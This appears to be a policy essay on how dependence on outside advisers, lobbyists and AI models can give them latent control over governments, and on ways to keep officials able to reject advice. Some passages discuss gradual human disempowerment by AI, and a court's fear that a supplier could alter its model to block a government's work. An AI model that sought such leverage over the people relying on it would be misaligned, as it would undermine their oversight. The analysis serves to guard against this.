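The best available evidence on whether limited expertise gives outsiders control over policy comes from American state legislatures, where many members work part-time with few staff. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) offers them pre-written bills. Conservative activists founded it in 1973, and companies pay most of its costs. In the early 2010s it reported about 2,000 state legislators as members, roughly a third of all state legislators. They paid $50 a year, while companies paid $7,000 to $25,000.

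*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) describes how committees of legislators and companies in the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) draft model bills, which member legislators then introduce in their own states. ALEC also answers research questions and supplies expert witnesses. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ALEC's ideas home, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

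To find out which states passed these bills, Hertel-Fernandez combined a leaked ALEC list of 231 successes in 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year. He measured capacity mainly by how legislators divided their time between policy work, such as studying bills, and other work, such as campaigning. His model predicts about 14 ALEC bills in the state where legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two in the state where they spent the largest. The median state passed three. ALEC also did better in states whose legislatures spent less per member on staff and other resources.

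The opposite result was also plausible. Earlier work by Lynda Powell suggested that interest groups have more influence over well-resourced legislatures, because seats there are worth more and candidates need more campaign money to win them. ALEC gives no campaign donations, so its success is hard to attribute to donations.

The effect of capacity also depended on what legislators already believed. In the most conservative state, moving from the best-resourced legislature to the worst-resourced added 11 ALEC bills. In the most liberal state it added three, which could be due to chance. This counts against the strongest version of the claim about control, because liberal legislators with hardly any staff could still turn down ALEC's bills. They knew what ALEC stood for, which took no skill in analysing legislation. Lack of expertise seems to have given the outside adviser influence mainly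 over legislators who already shared its aims.

An AI adviser offers less of this protection because its advice doesn't come from an organisation with known political views. An official who distrusts business lobbyists has no equally simple reason to distrust a model's paper on business taxes.

The study is limited because it covers only 49 states in one year and relies on ALEC's own list of its successes, which ALEC had reason to inflate. Voters who prefer small government may also choose both thinly staffed legislatures and pro-business laws. Hertel-Fernandez controlled for ideology and public attitudes to big business, but with so few states he couldn't control for every other factor.

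Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin later trained software to compare nearly 1,000 leaked model bills with state legislation from 1995 to 2013, rather than relying on ALEC's own count. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, they estimate that legislators derived 10,370 bills from the models and enacted 1,573 of them. That is about 83 laws a year across all the states, well below the 231 that ALEC listed for 1995 and the 115 it claimed for 2009. Either ALEC exaggerated or the software missed bills that legislators had disguised. The estimate still supports the finding that legislators copied on a large scale, but it doesn't by itself show that low capacity was the reason.

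### Servants of power

Some people think that outside consultants serve politicians rather than control them, and that politicians hire consultants after deciding what to do. An adviser hired for his endorsement has no latent control, because a politician who got an unwelcome recommendation would suppress the report and hire a different firm.

The lobbying research that Hertel-Fernandez builds on offers some support. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that effective lobbyists give information and help to legislators who already agree with them, much as a donor matches other people's gifts, rather than trying to convert opponents. This explains why low capacity made so little difference in liberal states. The evidence is about lobbyists, though, and may not apply to consultants, who sell to whoever pays them.

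A politician who has settled on an aim may leave many decisions about how to achieve it to an adviser. A minister might decide to cut £200 million from heating subsidies and ask an adviser how to do it. The adviser could recommend ending the subsidy for households above a certain income or cutting everyone's payment by a fifth. If both options save £200 million and the minister cares only about the total, she will approve whichever one the adviser recommends, so the adviser decides which households will have less money for heating. Corporate members of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) had this kind of influence, because their lawyers often wrote the text of bills whose general direction legislators already favoured.

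An adviser's endorsement can also remove a check on an official without giving the adviser control. An education minister whose analysts have found that a reading scheme doesn't work might hire a firm to say that it does. Her analysts are skilled enough to be right, but she bypasses them. AI makes this easier to do in private, since she can rephrase her question until a chatbot gives the answer she wants, without paying a firm that might worry about its reputation. That answer might convince the minister herself.

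### What refusing an adviser takes

An official who discovers that an adviser no longer suits her must still be able to stop using him. In another extension of their model, Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent go ahead but can reverse his decision later, at some loss to herself. She steps in only when she would lose more by leaving the decision alone. If removing an adviser would lose her 0.3, she will tolerate advice that loses her 0.2. An adviser who is harder to remove therefore has more control over all but the largest matters.

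The dispute over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, which began in February 2026, is a recent example of how hard it can be for a government to stop using an AI supplier. Goodwin and Salem note that the government gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and later relaxed the ban to allow some use. They take the long deadline as a sign that the government didn't really regard Claude as dangerous, but it could equally mean that agencies couldn't remove it any faster. The military, for instance, was using Claude through Palantir platforms in operations involving Iran.

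A ministry that stopped using an AI adviser would still have the adviser's assumptions in its old forecasts and briefings, and staff would keep copying from those documents. Some of this material may be impossible to find. Goodwin and Salem point out that nobody can reliably identify software written with Anthropic's coding tool as AI-written afterwards, and the same is true of policy papers.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August a California judge called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. By November Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government had opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC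 Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling let the department go on removing Claude, which it still hadn't finished doing seven months into the dispute.

The majority described something close to latent control. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered necessary. They found no bad motive and held that none was needed, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". But the fear was about a supplier switching off a tool, and there is little in the case about whether Claude's advice had influenced anyone's decisions.

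Customers can also lose a supplier they want to keep. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models at the time. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company responded by switching both models off for every customer. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic understood officials to be worried about a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. The company didn't think this justified withdrawing the model.

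This was a mild test for most users, because Fable 5 had been on general release for less than a week and Anthropic's older models stayed available. But a foreign finance ministry that had started using Fable 5 to cost a pension reform would have lost access to the model on a Friday because of a decision that neither the ministry nor its supplier had made. If the ministry had its own pension analysts, they could have finished the costing, though more slowly and less thoroughly. Otherwise it would have had to switch to another model, with nobody to explain why the new figures differed from the old ones.

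### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues describe a similar process in governments' use of AI, which they call "failure by success". Governments adopt AI because it works, use it more widely as a result, and discover only later that they can't easily take the work back. Aghion and Tirole's official follows the same path, since she stops learning because her adviser is so good. Wuttke and colleagues also raise the problem of contestability, which is whether anyone can effectively challenge an AI system's output. A right of appeal to a human official achieves little if that official is overworked or usually accepts the machine's answer.

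In one experiment, 1,198 people in Britain read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some descriptions had humans doing the work, others had AI doing it with clear benefits, and the rest added a warning about one risk of using AI. Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale when people read only about the benefits. But their sense of having lost control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5, and it reached 5.43 among people who read that the government was becoming dependent on AI. The experiment shows that people dislike dependence when they read about it, but not whether governments are becoming dependent, because the researchers wrote the descriptions.

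In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens' interests partly because they need those citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to care what people want, much as some oil-rich states can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in a permanent loss of human control over society, and possibly in human extinction.

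As in the argument about expertise, they expect politicians to keep making decisions in name while increasingly asking AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Anyone reviewing these decisions might need still more AI to understand them. They also suggest that rulers might welcome the change because officials can build up their own power or refuse orders on principle, while AI systems do neither if their owners can control them.

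Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people expect AI to replace a skill, they stop investing in it before AI can do the work. A ministry might cancel its training scheme for economists this year because it expects AI to do their work in 2031. If the AI arrived late or performed worse than expected, the ministry would still have lost the economists. Expertise could therefore decline even in departments that hardly use AI, and a study comparing heavy and light users would miss this decline.

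Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have usually fought over new technologies and changed how they were used. This is a fair criticism of how confidently the scenario is presented, because voters who feel they are losing control may punish the government responsible, and several governments have cut their use of consultants after public scandals.

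Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that resistance in one area weakens as power shifts in others, for instance because companies that profit from AI can spend more on influencing politicians, but they haven't measured this. In the American dispute, a government did turn against an AI supplier, but it needed many months to act on its decision. The case was also unusually favourable to resistance, because the supplier's refusal was public and the government knew exactly what it objected to. A ministry that had slowly stopped questioning its AI adviser would have no single event to object to.

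## What keeps a government able to reject advice

A ministry gets no warning when it slowly stops questioning its adviser, so any protection has to be a routine it follows even while it trusts the advice. Some routines preserve officials' skills, some help them check advice better, and others make it easier to leave a supplier. Most have had little or no testing in policy work, but several governments have tried to rebuild lost expertise.

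### Work that officials do without AI

One way to try to preserve officials' skills is to reserve some analysis for people. Jordan Urban of the Institute for Government suggests in Computer Weekly's *Technology is changing and so should the civil service* that departments keep some basic tasks for junior officials. For example, a recruit to a pensions team might write her first three evidence reviews herself and use AI for the rest. Urban also suggests sending would-be junior policy officials to the front line instead, where they could learn how the state operates before advising on it. He would start by reserving tasks and test front-line placements alongside, but he reports no trial of either.

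Practice without AI mainly requires time. According to an essay in Social Europe, an AI assistant saved 20,000 British civil servants about 26 minutes a day each in a government trial. That is nearly nine hours a month, so half a day of unaided practice each month would use less than half the time saved, even if the practice produced nothing useful. But the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that its own time savings had raised productivity, so there may be less time to spare.

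The same essay points out that aviation has pilots keep flying by hand, and that most institutions adopting AI do nothing equivalent. But automation seems to weaken pilots' ability to diagnose failures more than their manual skills. If the same is true of analysts, one who rebuilds a spreadsheet every month may be practising the wrong skill. It would probably be better to give her a costing with something missing and ask her to find it.

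Pilots can practise diagnosis in a simulator, where the instructor knows what the fault is. A department could similarly have officials practise on old papers whose results it now knows, such as a forecast of how many people would claim a benefit. It would also need someone to make sure the exercise goes ahead, because a director whose minister wants a paper by Friday will be tempted to cancel it.

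### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

An official can also write down her own answer and her main reason for it before she opens the AI's paper. This mainly helps her check the paper's advice. If she has written "keep the number 14 bus, because it serves the hospital" and the paper recommends closing the route without mentioning the hospital, she will probably notice the omission. She can also write "I don't know", which people seem much less willing to say once they have seen an AI's answer.

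A department that kept these notes would learn how often AI advice changes its officials' minds. That rate would be an imperfect test of latent control, since officials would sometimes be right to change their minds. But if they did so in 95% of their disagreements with the AI, the department should review a few of those cases.

The evidence comes from outside government. Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which people who started a task without AI kept more of their critical thinking, remembered more and produced better work. These benefits appeared when they had enough time, which officials often don't.

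Designed friction means building a tool so that its user has to do some of the thinking, which takes extra time. In their own experiment, people who had to answer planning questions spent 28 minutes on their first brief, compared with 16 minutes for the others. Over 1,000 briefings, that difference would add up to about five weeks of one official's time.

An AI judge rated the planners' first briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale. Human raters, who read a fifth of the briefs, put the difference at 0.44 points and saw the largest improvement in the feasibility of the recommendations. The evidence on memory is limited because participants only had to say what their briefs had been about. Among the half who replied, 65% of the planners and 46% of the others remembered the topic of the first brief.

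When people wrote a second brief without the planning questions, 37% of those who had used the questions before pasted the task's wording into the chat window, compared with 44% of those who had never seen them. They did this even though the best briefs could win a prize. A department that wants its officials to think before consulting the AI should therefore probably leave the questions switched on.

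### Testing what staff can do alone

The Social Europe essay proposes a "dependency index". An institution would periodically test its staff without their AI system and track the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance. The index would reveal a loss of skill that a director can't see by counting papers, though it wouldn't preserve any skill by itself. The essay claims almost no institution records this gap.

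A department should track how well officials score without AI, because the gap between their unaided and assisted scores is a poor measure of lost skill. Suppose officials score 60 out of 100 alone and 70 with AI, a gap of 10. If the supplier releases a better model and the assisted score rises to 85, the gap grows to 25, although nobody has lost any skill. If the unaided score then falls to 50 and the assisted score to 60, the gap returns to 10, although officials are less skilled than they were at the start.

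The test should cover how well officials judge analysis as well as how well they produce it. Officials could read ten papers from an adviser, some sound and some with planted errors, including at least one important omission. Without the sound papers, an official could get full marks by rejecting everything. Testing 200 analysts for one day a year would take 200 working days, or a little less than one full-time post. Someone would also have to write and mark the test, which gets harder as a department loses its experts.

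The essay also calls for a "defended boundary" between tasks that AI may take over and judgement that it shouldn't replace. AI could screen sources and make forecasts that people can check against events each day, but it couldn't draft the options in a minister's brief. This is sensible because AI's mistakes are most dangerous where nothing corrects them. But officials already draft briefings with AI, so a department would have to take back some of that work from AI.

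### Contracts that require teaching

A knowledge-transfer clause obliges a consultancy to teach officials how it did the work, so that they can do it next time. The clause helps the government keep its skills and makes the supplier easier to replace.

In 2021, Britain introduced the Consultancy Playbook, a guide for government departments. Dunton (2024) reports in *Chisholm admits in-house Crown Consultancy project was 'too difficult'* that Alex Chisholm, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, told members of parliament the playbook had "embedded" the practices departments must follow when they use consultants. He said departments should secure knowledge transfer, among other things. Yet the National Audit Office later heard that officials often leave this transfer until the end of a project, so written guidance doesn't seem to be enough.

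A stricter clause could let the department withhold a tenth of the fee until an official has changed an assumption in the consultants' model and rerun it without their help. The firm would probably charge more, since it might lose the next contract. But the department could check that it got what it paid for, which is rare when buying advice. The department should require the same test of AI suppliers, because a supplier could meet a clause without this test by handing over its code and standing instructions, even if no official learned anything.

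Britain has also introduced a rule that applies before a department relies on a supplier. Mondaq's *Insourcing And The Public Interest Test* explains that before most projects worth over £1 million, central government bodies must now consider whether they could do the work better themselves. The test should usually take no more than two days. It is meant to give departments enough time to build the capability, which they wouldn't have if they first considered doing the work themselves a month before a contract ends.

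### Models that governments build or host

Running its own AI can protect a government from a supplier that changes or withdraws a model, but how much depends on which parts of the system the government runs. Australia's GovAI Chat offers public servants AI tools "within a government-managed environment", according to the Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 4* for 2026–27. Managing the environment lets a government set the tool's instructions and keep records of its use. However, if a company controls the underlying model, it can still change or withdraw it.

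A government that runs its own copy of an openly published model doesn't depend on a company to keep the model available, so it could have carried on working when Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But its copy would gradually fall behind newer models and keep any bias it started with. Training a model from scratch would let the government choose the training text, but would cost much more.

None of these arrangements protects analysts' skill. A junior official learns no more about forecasting from a model her ministry owns than from one it rents. The ministry would also need engineers to maintain a model it owned, but they might be no better than anyone else at judging a paper on pensions.

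### A second adviser for Congress

A second, independent adviser makes advice easier to check because an official can focus on the points where the two advisers disagree. She can also turn to the second adviser if she loses confidence in the first. A second AI model is the cheapest option, but it may make the same errors as the first.

The United States Congress once had an office to help it judge advice for itself. In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they depended on the executive branch for scientific advice. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service, quotes a senator who said in 1963 that committees often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money". In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced about 750 assessments and other papers over two decades.

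Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink government. *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*, from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reports that the office had a staff of about 150 and an annual budget of $22 million. AIP's *Technology Assessment* (2007) puts the staff at about 200. Critics said that the office worked too slowly for legislators, that some of its reports were biased and that other bodies could do the same work.

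Replacing the OTA took a long time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, began producing technology assessments in 2002 and completed 16 by 2019. It hired its first chief scientist in 2008 and set up a dedicated team in 2019, 24 years after the OTA lost its funding. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 49 staff in 2019 and expected to have 175 in 2025.

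The GAO team only partly replaces the OTA. It issued six technology assessments in 2024, while the OTA released around 50 reports a year at its height, though these may have included shorter papers. The team is also vulnerable to the same kind of cut. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, by CSRL, an advocacy group that wants the OTA back, reports that a House committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's funding in June 2025. CSRL thought this would in effect abolish the team. The committee's vote didn't make the cut law, but a second adviser offers little protection if the people it advises can easily close it.

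Rebuilding took 24 years mostly because Congress didn't choose to do it sooner. It never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could have revived the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do so, but the final budget left the money out. Once Congress supported a dedicated GAO team, the team's planned staff more than tripled in six years. GAO had scientists to hire because universities and companies had kept training them after the OTA closed.

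### In-house consultants in Britain and Australia

Britain's Government Consulting Hub was meant to give departments an alternative to private consultancies. It opened in May 2021, with a planned staff of around 60 officials, and closed in January 2023. In *Government Consulting Hub*, a minister's answer to parliament, Quin (2023) put its total cost at £5.5 million, which departments paid through fees and a levy, and estimated that they had saved £4.3 million by using it instead of outside firms. The Cabinet Office says the hub also trained 526 civil servants.

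The Cabinet Office said that the hub closed because its work had become mature enough to move elsewhere, while the National Audit Office linked the closure to staff cuts. *Government ditches plan to reduce ‘consulting dependency’* points to the resignation of Lord Agnew, the minister who had championed the hub. Chisholm's explanation is the most informative about expertise. He said that a small group of consultants, however good, couldn't cover the range of government work.

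According to Chisholm, the hub added most value through triage, when its staff asked whether a department needed consultants at all and which parts of a project it had to outsource. An intelligent customer asks these questions, so the hub seems to have been better at helping departments buy advice than at replacing consultants.

Australian Government Consulting, which opened in 2023, has lasted longer. It takes on problems that are rare in any one agency but common across government. If forty agencies each redesign a grants programme once in ten years, the unit gets four such projects a year, and its staff can become good at them. This partly answers Chisholm's objection, because the unit doesn't try to do everything.

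The Australian government gave its in-house consulting unit A$10.9 million for its first two years. By July 2025 the unit had 32 staff and had replaced almost A$7 million of outside work, according to Media Dragon's *Are consultants really just a waste of human skin?* (2025), a blog post that reposted a news report. That was less than the unit's funding, although Brookes's *Government's in-house consultants race to self sufficiency* reports that it gave its services away at first. By May 2026 it had replaced about A$10 million of outside work over more than 40 projects. The government says that 80% of clients rated the unit better than private consultants.

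The unit is now permanent and should grow to 150 staff and up to 160 projects a year. One professor quoted in The Canberra Times' *Will the govt's in-house consulting firm work?* (2023) called the original plan for 38 staff "a flea on the back of a bear". Spending on consultants in published tenders also rose by about A$135 million in 2024–25, to A$756 million, according to *APS consulting spend has surged despite push to bring more work* (Athwal and Daniel, 2025). If each project replaces A$250,000 of outside work, as the average one has so far, the unit at full size would replace up to A$40 million a year, about 5% of the 2024–25 total.

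Australia has done far more by turning outside jobs into public service posts. The latest budget will bring the total to about 13,200, roughly a third of all growth in the public service since 2022. The government says this has rebuilt expertise in areas such as policy design and evaluation, but it has published counts of jobs and money, not measures of skill. Of the nearly 1,400 posts in the latest round, 1,250 are in front-line services, such as helping people with benefit claims.

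### Is lost expertise hard to recover?

These cases suggest that a government can hire experts fairly quickly when other employers have trained them. Britain took about a year to open its hub. In Australia, over 900 people applied for a handful of the consulting unit's first posts, according to the minister responsible (reported in Ashman, 2026, *The APS of 2027 Is Being Built Right Now*). Britain and the United States found it harder to keep paying for a unit after ministers or majorities changed. This gives some support to the claim that lost expertise is hard to recover, but the main obstacle so far has been political. None of the three governments has shown that its new staff judge advice better than their predecessors did, so the cases provide little evidence of how long it takes to recover the skill itself.

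Government may also already have some of the expertise it seems to lack, without people knowing where to find it. University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* describes a 2026 study that found internal consulting teams throughout the English health service. Many managers didn't know these teams existed and may have bought help that a neighbouring trust could have provided. A directory of these teams would cost far less than a new unit.

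Recovering from reliance on AI could be much harder than recovering from reliance on contractors. When Australia converted a contractor's job into a government job, it could hire the person already doing it and keep her knowledge. A department that has replaced its analysts with an AI system would have to recruit from universities, companies or other governments. If they had also stopped training analysts, it would have to start with people who had never done the work.

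### Does unaided work waste money?

For some work, it is wasteful to pay people to do what AI does better and faster. A department gains nothing by having analysts format references or write up minutes by hand, and a minister shouldn't receive a worse pension forecast so that a junior official can practise.

A junior analyst can practise by doing her own costing, comparing it with the AI's, and sending the minister the better one. This takes only her time. If ten analysts are each paid £60,000 a year and spend a tenth of their time on it, the practice costs £60,000 a year. It pays for itself if it gives the team at least an extra 3-in-10,000 chance each year of preventing a mistake that would cost £200 million.

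The calculation holds only if analysts with more practice would catch mistakes that the AI misses. If AI became so reliable that experts never improved on it, practice would be much less useful for checking its advice, but would still help a department that had to switch suppliers or explain a policy to the people affected. Until then, the money is best spent on practice in areas where decisions are large and hard to undo.

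### How small can the core be?

A department needs only enough experts to act as an intelligent customer. The number depends partly on how long a replacement takes to train. If an expert stays for ten years on average and her successor needs two years to become competent, the post lacks an expert for two years in every twelve. A second expert in the same subject makes it much less likely that the department has no expert in it at all. The table assumes that experts leave independently.

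| Posts per subject | Time with no expert if training takes 2 years | Time with no expert if training takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 3% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 4 | Under 0.1% | 1% |

A department would need 30 posts to have three in each of ten subjects. If training took two years, trainees would hold about five of those posts at any time. If one person could check a briefing in a day, checking 1,000 briefings a year would take each of the other 25 people about 40 days. That would leave them most of the year to do their own analysis and keep in practice.

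Thirty expert posts at £60,000 each would cost £1.8 million a year, which is affordable. But the experts would have to work in departments and know particular subjects, because Britain's central hub couldn't cover everything. They should also get involved before anyone buys the work. McCahill's *Investments in DOT staff can lower project costs* reports that one respondent to a survey of American highway officials and contractors said builders add the risk of an unclear specification to their price.

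A small core is also fragile because several experts may leave for the same reason. A department could lose all three pension specialists in the same year to a hiring freeze, an early-retirement offer or a better-paying employer nearby, leaving nobody to train their successors. It could reduce this risk by lending specialists to other departments or keeping in touch with those who retire. Treating three as the minimum and starting to train a fourth before anyone leaves would be safer still.
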